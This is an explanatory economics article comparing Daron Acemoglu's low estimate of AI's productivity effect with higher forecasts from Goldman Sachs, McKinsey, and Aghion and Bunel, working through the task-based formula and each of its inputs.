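# Daron Acemoglu's "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" and the dispute over AI productivity forecasts

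## The forecasts in dispute and how to compare them

Economists' forecasts of how much artificial intelligence will raise productivity differ by a factor of ten or more. The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by a total of no more than 0.66% over ten years. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital.

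Acemoglu was responding to much higher forecasts. At the investment bank Goldman Sachs, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues estimated in March 2023 that generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images and code) could eventually raise world GDP by 7% and annual US productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points for ten years. According to Acemoglu, the consultancy McKinsey expected AI and other automation together to add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth in advanced economies over the coming decade. He mentions even higher forecasts in a footnote and then sets them aside: a baseline from Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which GDP doubles in ten years, and Tom Davidson's 2021 work on "explosive" growth.

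Accounts of the dispute often list such numbers together. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, an article for MIT's business school, Walsh lists Goldman's 7% and a McKinsey figure of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion before turning to Acemoglu's "nontrivial, but modest" effect. Readers can't tell from such a list how far apart the forecasters are, because the first number is a share of world GDP, the second is in dollars, and Acemoglu's main result concerns US TFP.

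### Converting TFP into GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the final goods and services a country produces in a year. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour. It rises when total factor productivity (TFP) rises, but also when each worker has more capital to work with. A firm that buys its clerks faster computers may get more output per clerk without getting more output per unit of labour and capital combined.

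A standard equation links these quantities:

growth of GDP = growth of TFP + *α* × growth of capital + (1 − *α*) × growth of labour

Here *α* is capital's share of national income, which Acemoglu sets at 0.43. If the number of workers stays the same and capital grows in step with output, GDP growth equals TFP growth divided by 1 − *α*, so a TFP gain of 0.66% raises GDP by 0.66% / 0.57, or 1.16%. Of this increase, 0.66 percentage points come directly from the TFP gain and 0.50 from the extra capital. Acemoglu treats this as the natural benchmark because generative AI does not seem to require huge investments from the businesses that use it, as opposed to those that build it.

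The paper also gives other GDP figures, each based on a different assumption. Acemoglu suspects that AI will save less in tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. Allowing for these "hard-to-learn" tasks lowers the TFP gain to 0.53% and the GDP gain to 0.93% (0.90% in one passage of the journal version). If businesses instead invest as heavily as they did in earlier automation technologies, GDP rises by 1.4% to 1.56%. Acemoglu does not count the extra GDP from this investment as a further benefit to the public, because people consume less to make the investment possible. In a separate illustration that Acemoglu calls "very speculative", AI raises GDP by 2% but lowers welfare by 0.72%, because some of the new products, such as addictive social media, do harm.

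Goldman's forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year compounds to about 16% over ten years, the period Acemoglu's estimates cover. The fair comparison is with Acemoglu's 1.16%, because both figures include the effect of extra capital. On that basis, Goldman's forecast is about 14 times as large. Comparing 16% with Acemoglu's 0.66%, which leaves out extra capital, overstates the gap at 24 times. Comparing 1.5 with 0.66 makes Goldman's forecast look only a little over twice as large, because it sets an annual gain against a ten-year one.

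### Why both 0.7% and 0.66% circulate

Acemoglu estimated a TFP gain of 0.71% in a draft he circulated in April 2024. He lowered the figure to 0.66% in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that May. The figure was the same when *Economic Policy* published the article online later in 2024, and the final version appeared in the journal's 2025 volume. Both figures round to 0.7%.

The revision from 0.71% to 0.66% appears to come from one step in the calculation. Acemoglu assumes that AI cuts labour costs by 27% in the tasks where businesses use it, and has to convert this into a cut in total costs, which include capital. Multiplying 27% by a single labour share of 0.57 gives a saving of 15.4%, which leads to the 0.71% result. The published version uses the labour shares of individual industries, which lowers the saving to 14.4% and the result to 0.66%. If this reconstruction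 is right, the revision refined the method and did not reflect a changed view of AI.

### How Goldman Sachs reached 1.5 points a year

Hatzius and colleagues started from O*NET, a database of the tasks that make up more than 900 US occupations. They judged that generative AI could take on 13 of its 39 types of work activity, up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. That limit includes working out the interest cost of financing a new building but excludes analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital, which is at level 6. They also assumed that AI could not automate occupations in which people spend much of their time outdoors or doing physical labour. On these assumptions, AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks.

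They then assumed that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work, which make up 7% of employment. Another 63% of workers have jobs where AI could do a smaller but substantial share, and these workers would become more productive. AI would have little effect on the remaining 30%. The productivity forecast is the sum of the labour saved through displacement, the productivity gains of workers who keep their jobs, and the output of displaced workers once they find new, slightly less productive jobs.

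Most of the 1.5 points comes from workers who keep their jobs. With no displacement, the forecast falls only to about 1.2 points. Goldman's economists took the size of these workers' productivity gain from five academic studies of firms that had adopted earlier kinds of AI, so the forecast depends more on these studies than on the detailed task count. In the median study, adoption raised the growth of output per worker by 2.6 points a year. Hatzius and colleagues concede that such results are hard to extrapolate to generative AI. Firms quick to adopt a new technology may also have been outpacing their competitors anyway, and any gains they make at competitors' expense add nothing to national output.

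The bank took some reassurance from history. Annual US labour productivity growth was around 1.5 percentage points higher for a decade after the electric motor had spread widely, and again after the personal computer had. Even so, Hatzius and colleagues thought AI could plausibly add anywhere from 0.3 to 3.0 points, and they were uncertain enough in 2023 to leave it out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts.

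### What McKinsey's range covers

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, also from 2023, combines two estimates. In the first, the firm's analysts valued 63 business uses of generative AI, such as writing personalised marketing emails, at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year worldwide. In the second, they modelled when technology could perform each of about 2,100 work activities across 850 occupations, when it would cost less than the worker, and how long businesses would take to adopt it. They found that existing technology could in principle automate activities that fill 60% to 70% of employees' time. But in their scenarios, half of today's work activities are not actually automated until sometime between 2030 and 2060.

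In its own summary, McKinsey estimates that all this automation would add 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year to world productivity growth from 2023 to 2040, provided that displaced workers move into work at least as productive as what they did in 2022. Generative AI contributes only 0.1 to 0.6 points, about a fifth of the total. The range that Acemoglu quotes for advanced economies, 1.5 to 3.4 points, also covers AI and other automation technologies together, so it is a poor comparison for an estimate of AI's effect alone.

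Acemoglu also attributes McKinsey's dollar figure, $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, entirely to generative AI. But McKinsey's estimate for generative AI is $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion, and the larger figure includes another $11 trillion to $17.7 trillion that McKinsey expects from older kinds of AI and analytics.

### The forecasts on one scale

The table converts each forecast into a ten-year gain in GDP or in output per worker, which are equal if the number of workers and their hours do not change. The last column divides that gain by Acemoglu's 1.16%.

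| Forecast | As published | Ten-year gain | Multiple of 1.16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, main estimate | 0.66% on TFP, in total | 1.16% | 1 |
| Acemoglu, allowing for hard-to-learn tasks | 0.53% on TFP, in total | 0.93% | 0.8 |
| Acemoglu, with heavy investment | 1.4–1.56% on GDP, in total | 1.4–1.56% | 1.2–1.3 |
| Hatzius and colleagues, baseline | 1.5 points a year | 16% | 14 |
| Hatzius and colleagues, much less powerful AI | 0.3 points a year | 3% | 2.6 |
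| Hatzius and colleagues, much more powerful AI | 2.9 points a year | 33% | 29 |
| McKinsey, generative AI only, world | 0.1–0.6 points a year | 1–6% | 0.9–5 |
| McKinsey, all automation, world | 0.5–3.4 points a year | 5–40% | 4–34 |

McKinsey disagrees with Acemoglu much less than its headline range suggests. The bottom of its range for generative AI is slightly below Acemoglu's main estimate, and the top is about five times as large. Goldman is the outlier, especially since its forecast covers only generative AI, while Acemoglu means his 0.66% to include other kinds of AI, such as computer vision.

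Goldman's 7% figure for world GDP is hard to reconcile with the bank's other numbers. Hatzius and colleagues expect AI to add 1.4 points a year to productivity growth across the countries they cover, which would compound to about 15% over ten years. They say the effect would probably reach poorer countries later, which may explain some of the difference, but they do not show how they get from one figure to the other. Goldman's US productivity figure is better to compare with Acemoglu's.

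A larger complication is that the two forecasts cover different decades. Acemoglu's began when his paper appeared, while Goldman's begins once about half of businesses have adopted generative AI. The electric motor and the personal computer each took roughly 20 years to reach that level of adoption. Goldman's public summary, *Generative AI could raise global GDP by 7 percent*, omits this starting point and gives the timeframe only as "a 10-year period". If Goldman's projected gains take 20 years to arrive instead of ten, the annual boost falls to about 0.7 percentage points and the gain over the first ten years is about 7%, six times Acemoglu's figure.

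### Goldman's forecasts since 2023

When the bank's economists put AI into a forecast with dates, their estimate was far smaller. According to Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who wrote the 2023 study, expect AI to start measurably affecting US GDP in 2027 and to add 0.4 percentage points to growth by 2034. They still assume AI could ultimately automate about 25% of work tasks in advanced economies.

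If the boost rises in a straight line from zero in 2026 to 0.4 points in 2034, it adds up to about 1.8% of GDP. If it is the full 0.4 points every year from 2027, the total is about 3.2%. The forecast through 2034 is therefore between one and a half and three times Acemoglu's 1.16%, far less than fourteen times.

Briggs has not adopted Acemoglu's view. When Goldman Sachs (2024) asked whether more than $1 trillion of planned spending on AI would pay off, it placed Acemoglu and the bank's own Jim Covello among the sceptics and Briggs among the optimists. The bank's later publications mostly concern when the gains will arrive. Goldman Sachs' *What is the US economy's potential growth rate* (2025) forecasts that sustainable growth will average 2.1% a year from 2025 to 2029 and speed up early in the 2030s as AI contributes more. Goldman Sachs' *The global economy forecast to post sturdy growth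 in 2026* describes the largest productivity benefits as "still a few years off". The bank's long-run estimate of job losses has also hardly changed. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman expected AI to displace 6% to 7% of workers eventually, compared with 7% in the 2023 study.

In September 2026 Goldman Sachs introduced *Understanding the Macro Impact of AI* (2026), a discussion with its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, by describing AI's impact as a "multi-decade structural shift rather than an overnight revolution". A month later, Lichtenberg (2026) covered the bank's view of growth under a headline that seems to point the other way, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*. But a boost to GDP need not be a boost to productivity. GDP includes spending on data centres in the year that companies build them, whether or not anyone later produces more with them,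 and that spending has been very large. Fortune reported that analysts expected the largest cloud companies to make $667 billion of capital investment in 2026, up 62% on the year before. Acemoglu's 0.66% and Goldman's 1.5 points are forecasts of what businesses will gain from using AI, not of this construction boom.

Goldman and Acemoglu roughly agree on how much work AI could affect. Goldman estimates that AI could automate a quarter of US work tasks, and Acemoglu estimates that a fifth are exposed to it. They disagree about how many of those tasks businesses will find worth giving to AI within ten years, and how much businesses will save on each.

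## The theory: how savings on tasks add up to national productivity

Acemoglu estimates AI's effect on national productivity by multiplying the share of GDP in tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. He derives this rule from a task-based model, in which businesses produce output by combining many tasks, such as drafting a contract, checking an invoice or lifting a patient. Either labour or capital can do each task, and businesses choose whichever costs less, so a task moves from labour to capital when software becomes cheaper than a worker.

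The elasticity of substitution measures how readily businesses use more of a task when it becomes cheaper relative to others. Acemoglu sets it near 0.5. If drafting becomes 10% cheaper relative to other tasks, businesses use only about 5% more of it relative to those tasks, so its share of their spending falls. Economists call tasks with an elasticity below one complements. For example, a hospital may do a little more paperwork when paperwork becomes cheaper, but it can't use paperwork in place of nursing.

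AI can raise productivity through four channels in this model. It can automate tasks that people do now. It can make people better at the tasks they keep, which Acemoglu calls task complementarity, for instance by helping an electrician diagnose a fault faster. It can improve work that machines already do, which he calls deepening of automation, as in detecting card fraud. And it can create new tasks and products. Only automation and task complementarity count towards the 0.66%.

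### Deriving Hulten's theorem

In an economy with three tasks, writing might account for 20% of GDP, running machines for 30% and caring for patients for 50%. If AI cuts the cost of writing by 25%, the economy can produce what it did before with 5% fewer inputs, because 20% × 25% = 5%. Hulten's theorem, which the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978, turns this reasoning into a general rule for small changes.

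GDP is the sum of the amounts of each task, *y*, weighted by their prices, *p*:

*Y* = Σ *pᵢyᵢ*

For simplicity, suppose there is a single kind of input, labour, and that each unit of it produces *Aᵢ* units of task *i*. If *xᵢ* units of labour work on the task, then *yᵢ* = *Aᵢxᵢ*. In a competitive economy, the price of a task equals what one more unit of it adds to output. A small change in output is therefore

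d*Y* = Σ *pᵢxᵢ* d*Aᵢ* + Σ *pᵢAᵢ* d*xᵢ*

The first sum is the gain from higher productivity if every worker stays put. The second is the effect of moving workers between tasks. In an efficient economy, one more worker adds the same value in every task, because otherwise some business could gain by moving a worker from one task to another. So *pᵢAᵢ* equals the wage everywhere, and the second sum is the wage times the change in the total number of workers. That number is fixed, so the second sum is zero. Dividing what remains by *Y* gives

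d ln TFP = Σ (GDP share of task *i* × cost saving in task *i*)

With both labour and capital in the model, the same argument applies to each.

Moving workers between tasks matters a little unless the saving is tiny. In the three-task economy, a 25% saving on writing raises output by 5.3% if businesses keep the old mix of tasks and by 5.6% if they choose the best new mix, so reallocation adds 0.3 percentage points. With a saving of 2.5%, it adds less than 0.003 points. Economists call this effect second-order because a saving a tenth as large makes the gain from reallocation about a hundred times smaller.

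### When the changes are large

The table applies the theorem to bigger and bigger savings on writing. The second column multiplies writing's 20% share of GDP by the saving, as Acemoglu does. The third treats a large improvement as many small ones and compounds them, keeping writing's share at 20%. The last column gives the exact answer for an elasticity of 0.5.

| Fall in the cost of writing | Share × cost saving | Compounded with a fixed share | Exact gain in output |
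|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 5% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 19.8% | 151% | 49% |
| 100% | 20% | no limit | 56% |

Acemoglu's version of the formula underestimates the productivity gain, because businesses can always keep their old mix of tasks and will change it only if they gain more by doing so. With his inputs the error is small, since an exact calculation with an elasticity of 0.5 gives about 0.69% instead of 0.66%. An estimate ten times higher would therefore have to rest on different inputs or on channels the formula omits.

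Compounding with a fixed share errs in the other direction, overstating the gain, and the error is much larger. When writing becomes a hundred times cheaper, its share of spending falls from 20% to 2.4%, so further improvements add little. Even if writing were free, output would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to do other work, such as running machines and caring for patients. In 2019, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the general correction to Hulten's theorem. They found that when tasks or industries are complements, the economy gains less from large improvements, and loses more from large setbacks, than the theorem implies.

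Firms may also use AI to waste less of what they buy from other firms, but Acemoglu's formula counts only savings on labour, so it would miss any savings on materials. McNerney, Savoie and colleagues (2018), in *How production networks amplify economic growth*, extended Hulten's theorem to chains of suppliers and tested the result on 35 industries in 40 countries. Between 1995 and 2009, cheaper inputs lowered the average industry's prices by 1.65% a year, compared with 1.06% from the industry's own improvements. The study predates generative AI, so it can't show how large AI's savings on materials would be.

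### Weak links

Computing is a real example of a task that became almost free. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, yet its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses what someone in 1970 would have predicted on learning how cheap computing was about to become. Few would have guessed that US growth would stay at about 2% a year.

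Jones calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links". The idea is also known as the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. The shuttle would have been lost even if every other part had been perfect. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find the pattern in national accounts. The share of US business income paid to computers and other information technology rose to about 4.3% during the dot-com boom. It has since fallen to 3.0% even though the amount of computing has grown enormously, as an elasticity below one predicts.

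They then simulate an economy in which machines gradually take over both production and research. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years and eventually reaches 5% a year or more. But output per person is only 4% higher by 2040, and 19% higher by 2060, than it would have been with constant growth of 2% a year. Over this period, the result is almost the same whether machines eventually do everything or people keep a small set of tasks forever. The 4% isn't directly comparable with Acemoglu's 1.16%, because the constant-growth path already includes automation at its historical pace. Some of AI's contribution could be to keep growth at 2%.

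Jones and Tonetti warn that better data could change these results, because they relied on ChatGPT's estimates of how quickly businesses had automated tasks in the past. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* makes the more basic criticism that the model contains little about AI, and that its building blocks would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago. Someone who expects AI to automate work far faster than earlier machines did has no reason to accept a simulation fitted to those machines.

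Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports very different results, using a model called GATE in which growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. This conflicts with weak links less than it seems to, because weak links limit how much a given amount of automation can raise output, while the growth rate also depends on how fast the automation happens. With an elasticity of 0.5, making 30% of tasks free roughly doubles output, which adds about 3.6% a year to growth if it takes 20 years and almost 20% a year if it takes four.

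In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively but doubt that the economy will do the same. They call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they stress that they aren't making a forecast. They recommend thinking first about how rich a country will be and then about growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, it becomes ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

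Moll and Imas don't think economic theory rules out such growth. An ordinary textbook model can produce an explosion once capital replaces labour, because the shortage of workers no longer limits output. But several things would all have to go right:

- Businesses would have to automate quickly across the whole economy.
- People would have to keep spending heavily on the automated goods, instead of shifting their money to human company, scarce land or other things AI can't supply.
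- Someone would have to buy the extra output, and firms would have to invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI would have to do little economic damage.
- AI would have to automate research and speed up technological progress.

They have bet money that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Even in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic's institute, growth reaches double digits only in the scenario labeled extreme.

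Economists who agree about bottlenecks can still make very different forecasts for the next decade. Moll and Imas are sceptics only by the AI industry's standards. If growth without AI would be about 2%, their baseline makes GDP 21% to 34% larger after ten years than it would have been without AI. That gain is roughly 18 to 29 times Acemoglu's 1.16% and well above Goldman's 16%.

### Improving work that machines already do

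The most serious objection to Acemoglu's estimate is that it omits two channels. He leaves out one of them, deepening, because generative AI affects different tasks from the ones that robots, factory equipment and earlier software took over. That may be true of chatbots, but the 0.66% covers more than generative AI, so the omission needs a better defence. Banks already use software to detect fraud, factories already use machines to check quality, and better AI can improve both.

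Deepening appears to have mattered a great deal historically. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a business switches as soon as the machine's cost falls to the worker's. The gains come later, as the machine improves faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the productivity of machines has grown at least 5 percentage points a year faster than productivity from all other sources. They calculate that if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, there would have been essentially no US private-sector TFP growth from then until 2023.

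By the same logic, once a business gives a task to AI in 2026, the task is automated, and every later improvement in AI deepens that automation. Acemoglu's calculation uses a single figure for the saving on that task, so it can allow for a bigger saving only if someone raises the figure, as other economists do.

### New tasks and products

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, criticized Acemoglu's whole method on his blog *Marginal Revolution* when the first draft appeared in April 2024. He thought AI could plausibly raise annual TFP growth by about 0.7 percentage points, ten times what Acemoglu had estimated. But his main complaint was that Acemoglu had assumed his conclusion that the gains would be small, by using a model that doesn't let AI do anything new.

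Cowen compared AI to international trade, which raises productivity partly by driving the least productive firms out of business. Acemoglu's formula leaves out this effect because, as the derivation above shows, it assumes that a worker already adds as much value at one firm as at another, so moving workers from bad firms to good ones gains nothing. If bad firms survive because customers are slow to switch or competition is weak, AI could bring an extra gain by pushing them out, though it could also cause a loss if it helps dominant firms restrict output and raise prices. Cowen gives no estimate of the net effect.

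Cowen put even more weight on new goods. A new product can benefit people far more than a modest discount on something they already buy, because before it existed they couldn't buy it at any price. His example was Character.AI, then a very popular service for talking to chatbots that play characters. Acemoglu's core model contains only one final good. Cowen also objected to treating TFP as the measure of consumer welfare, since what matters to people is how much more a product is worth to them than it costs. That gap may never appear in GDP, and Moll and Imas likewise warn that GDP may miss some of AI's benefits.

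Acemoglu gave three reasons for leaving out new tasks. First, new tasks are hard to measure, and the studies he used don't cover them. Second, the technology industry is focusing on automation and on making money online, for example through digital advertising, rather than on creating new tasks. Third, the most beneficial uses of AI may require new institutions, policies and regulations. Cowen disputes the claim about the industry's priorities and points out that none of these reasons implies that the gains would be small.

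The difficulty of measuring new tasks is a good reason to leave them out of the calculation, but not to describe the result as "no more than" 0.66%. That wording depends on the other two reasons, which are predictions about companies and governments. Acemoglu himself accepts that new tasks can raise productivity by more than savings on existing tasks do. If companies develop many useful new tasks, AI's total effect could exceed 0.66%, because that estimate counts only savings on existing tasks.

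In a June 2026 interview, Acemoglu called new tasks "the real pathway to true human complementarity" and gave the example of podcasts, which greatly expanded the demand for news (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He said huge gains from automation alone would need "something close to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can). This fits his formula, in which a 10% rise in TFP would require, for example, savings of 30% on tasks that make up a third of GDP. AI that is good at only a few kinds of work can't reach that many tasks. But his remark applies only to automation, and Cowen's case for large gains mostly concerns new products.

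### AI in science

Acemoglu left out faster scientific progress because in 2024 he thought large scientific advances from AI were unlikely within ten years. In mathematics, such advances came in less than three years. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The next day, Moll and Imas cited the result as evidence that the explosion in capabilities was already happening.

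A proof adds almost nothing to GDP by itself. National accounts record what OpenAI spent on staff and computing, but nobody buys the theorem. Productivity rises only when businesses turn new knowledge into cheaper or better products, which can take years of engineering, testing and investment. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve (2026) judged in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity growth had been small so far, though they did most of their analysis in June, before the Navier–Stokes result. Acemoglu was wrong about how soon AI would make major discoveries, but he could still be right about how much they will add to output by 2034.

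The ten-year limit matters more here than for office work. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise productivity once as people adopt them, from those with longer-lasting effects, such as the dynamo, which led to many further inventions across the economy, and the microscope, which made research itself more productive. If AI resembles the microscope, much of its benefit will arrive after Acemoglu's forecast ends. Cowen argued that large gains in years 10 to 15 would make Acemoglu's paper misleading even if its ten-year figure were correct. He also asked where ordinary productivity growth stops and "new science" begins, since better software engineering could count as either.

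Automating research doesn't guarantee fast growth, however. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation, machines take over research, but growth speeds up only slowly because research has weak links too. For example, an AI might propose a thousand promising drugs in an afternoon, but researchers would still have to test them on patients.

### New tasks that do harm

Acemoglu puts numbers on new tasks only in his illustration of harmful ones, in which activity worth 2% of GDP lowers welfare by 0.72%. He appears to base this on an experiment about TikTok and Instagram by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues (2023). On average across the two apps, students wanted about $53 to give up their account for four weeks if everyone else stayed, but would have paid about $19 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many used the apps mainly because others did. Dividing $19 by $53 gives a loss of about 36 cents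 for each dollar of value that users seem to get, and 36% of 2% is 0.72%.

The example shows that GDP and welfare can move in opposite directions, but it is of little help in predicting what AI will do. Acemoglu has no data showing that new AI products will trap their users like this, or that they will add up to 2% of GDP. Cowen doubted the comparison with social media, since people who make pictures or songs with AI seem to do it for fun rather than under pressure from friends. Acemoglu doesn't subtract the harm from his main estimate of 0.66%, so rejecting the example doesn't change that estimate.

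## The task studies: how the same formula gives 0.66% or 6.8%

Nobody has measured, for the whole economy, either the share of GDP in tasks that AI will affect or the average cost saving on them. Acemoglu therefore splits each into two parts and takes a value for every part from earlier research:

TFP gain = exposed share of tasks × profitable share × labour cost saving × labour's share of costs

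0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu multiplies the exposed share by the profitable share and so expects AI to affect 4.6% of the economy's work within ten years. Because the formula multiplies all four inputs together, moderately more optimistic values for each produce a far larger forecast.

### Where Acemoglu's inputs come from

The exposed share, 19.9%, comes from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), in which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had human raters and GPT-4 rate how much of each O*NET task a language model could do. Acemoglu set out to count the tasks in which AI could do more than half the work, and weighted them by their share of the economy.

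Acemoglu takes the profitable share from *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that automation would save US businesses money on only 23% of the work that computer vision (software that interprets images) could do. He applies this figure to every kind of exposed task.

Acemoglu takes his estimate of the labour saving from two experiments with generative AI. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave about 450 professionals short writing assignments, such as press releases and reports, and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-service agents in *Generative AI at Work* (2023). Agents resolved 14% more problems per hour once they had a tool that suggested replies. Beginners improved by about a third, while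 the most experienced agents hardly improved. Acemoglu averages the 40% and the 14% to get a labour saving of 27%.

In a third experiment, Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) found a larger effect. They asked 95 programmers to write a simple web server, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished in 55.8% less time. Acemoglu left this result out of his baseline because the programmers did only one narrowly defined task. Including it raises the average saving to 37% and the TFP gain to 0.89%.

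### Hard-to-learn tasks

Acemoglu doubts that AI will save 27% on every task. A model can easily learn to confirm the identity of a customer who has lost a password, because the steps are simple and success is obvious. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is harder, because the right answer depends on the patient's circumstances and the doctor may never learn whether the diagnosis was correct. Acemoglu argues that AI will mostly learn to imitate people on such tasks, so it will seldom outperform them.

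Acemoglu classes about 73% of the exposed work as easy to learn and keeps the 27% saving there. He assumes a 7% saving for the rest, about a quarter as much. The average saving falls to 0.73 × 27% + 0.27 × 7% = 21.6%, which lowers the TFP gain to 0.53%.

The 7% is a guess, not an experimental result. Some later evidence suggests that it is too low, since AI has greatly sped up consulting and management tasks that have no single right answer. But the choice has little effect on the TFP gain, which would be 0.48% if AI saved nothing on hard-to-learn tasks and the original 0.66% if it saved 27% on them too.

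### Why Aghion and Bunel get ten times as much

Philippe Aghion, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and Simon Bunel of the Banque de France put different numbers into the same formula. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, reached a TFP gain of 6.8% over ten years:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

They also calculated that AI would add 0.07 points a year, as in Acemoglu's estimate, if every input took the lowest value they considered plausible, and 1.24 points if every input took the highest.

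The table breaks the tenfold gap down by input. The fourth column shows what Acemoglu's 0.66% would become if only that input changed. The last column measures each input's contribution to the gap on a logarithmic scale, because the inputs are multiplied together. The ratios match those in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, a web page from MIT Stone Center, last updated in November 2026, that sets the two calculations side by side and lets readers try their own values. Acemoglu is one of the centre's directors.

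| Input | Acemoglu → Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | TFP gain if only this changes | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% → 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% | 47% |
| Profitable share | 23% → 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% | 33% |
| Labour cost saving | 27% → 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% | 17% |
| Labour's share of costs | 0.535 → 0.57 | 1.07 | 0.7% | 3% |

Four-fifths of the gap therefore comes from how much work AI will affect, and less than a fifth from how much it saves on each task. The labour share explains little of it, since Aghion and Bunel took their figure of 0.57 from Acemoglu, probably from the April 2024 draft.

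### How much work is exposed

Acemoglu's 20% appears to be too low by his own definition. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), a study for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, Arnon traced the problem to how Eloundou and colleagues scored tasks. They sorted tasks into five bands by how much of the work AI could do: none, less than half, 50% to 90%, 90% to 99%, or all of it. To simplify calculations, they also gave the bands scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

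Acemoglu read the scores as percentages. Tasks in the 50% to 90% band have a score of 0.5, so he assumed AI could do exactly half the work in each and excluded them. His 20% therefore covers only tasks in which AI could do at least 90% of the work. Arnon restores the 50% to 90% band, counting each of its tasks as 70% exposed, and finds that 40% of labour income is exposed. This change alone raises Acemoglu's TFP gain to about 1.3%.

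Aghion and Bunel's 60% is less convincing. It comes from an International Monetary Fund study by Carlo Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who rated occupations by the human abilities they require. The 60% is the share of workers in highly exposed occupations, so a lawyer counts in full even if AI can do only part of a lawyer's work. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that the study doesn't give a share of GDP, but assume it would be similar. Arnon's task ratings suggest the two could differ widely, since about a quarter of the work in office and administrative jobs, the most exposed group, is not exposed, and in management jobs half of it isn't. Of the three figures, 40% fits the formula best.

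### Whether AI pays for itself

The 23% is the weakest of Acemoglu's inputs. Svanberg and colleagues illustrate their method with a small bakery that employs five bakers at $48,000 a year each. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled is about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera that did the checking would save about $14,000 a year in wages. That is far less than the bakery would have to pay engineers to build and maintain the system.

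The researchers made the same comparison for 414 visual tasks across US businesses. They asked workers how accurate a system would have to be, estimated the cost of training one to that standard, and compared the cost over five years with the wages the system would save. Larger firms could profitably automate much more of their visual work than smaller ones, but even a firm with 5,000 employees could automate less than a tenth of it.

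The 23% figure is a poor guide to what generative AI will do by 2034, for three reasons. The study covered only visual tasks, which account for 1.6% of US pay, but Acemoglu applies the figure to a fifth of the economy. The researchers calculated it at the prices of the time, and he uses it for a whole decade. They also considered only systems good enough to replace a worker on a task, whereas in the experiments behind Acemoglu's 27%, AI helped people who were still doing the work. A business can gain from giving a clerk a chatbot even if a system to replace the clerk would cost too much.

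The most important assumption is that each firm builds its own system. Svanberg and colleagues found that if one system served the entire country, automation would already be cost-effective for 88% of visual work. Four of the five researchers returned to the question two years later in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), using a model in which AI could do part of a task and leave the rest to a person. The difference was even larger in this model. Automation was cost-effective for 10.8% of visual work if every firm built its own system, but for 96.7% if firms in the same industry group shared one.

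In Acemoglu's formula, a profitable share of 10.8% would lower the TFP gain to 0.3%, and a share of 96.7% would raise it to 2.8%. Generative AI is closer to the higher case, where firms share the cost of a model, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell the same models to millions of customers. A bakery that wants help with its invoices doesn't have to pay to train its own.

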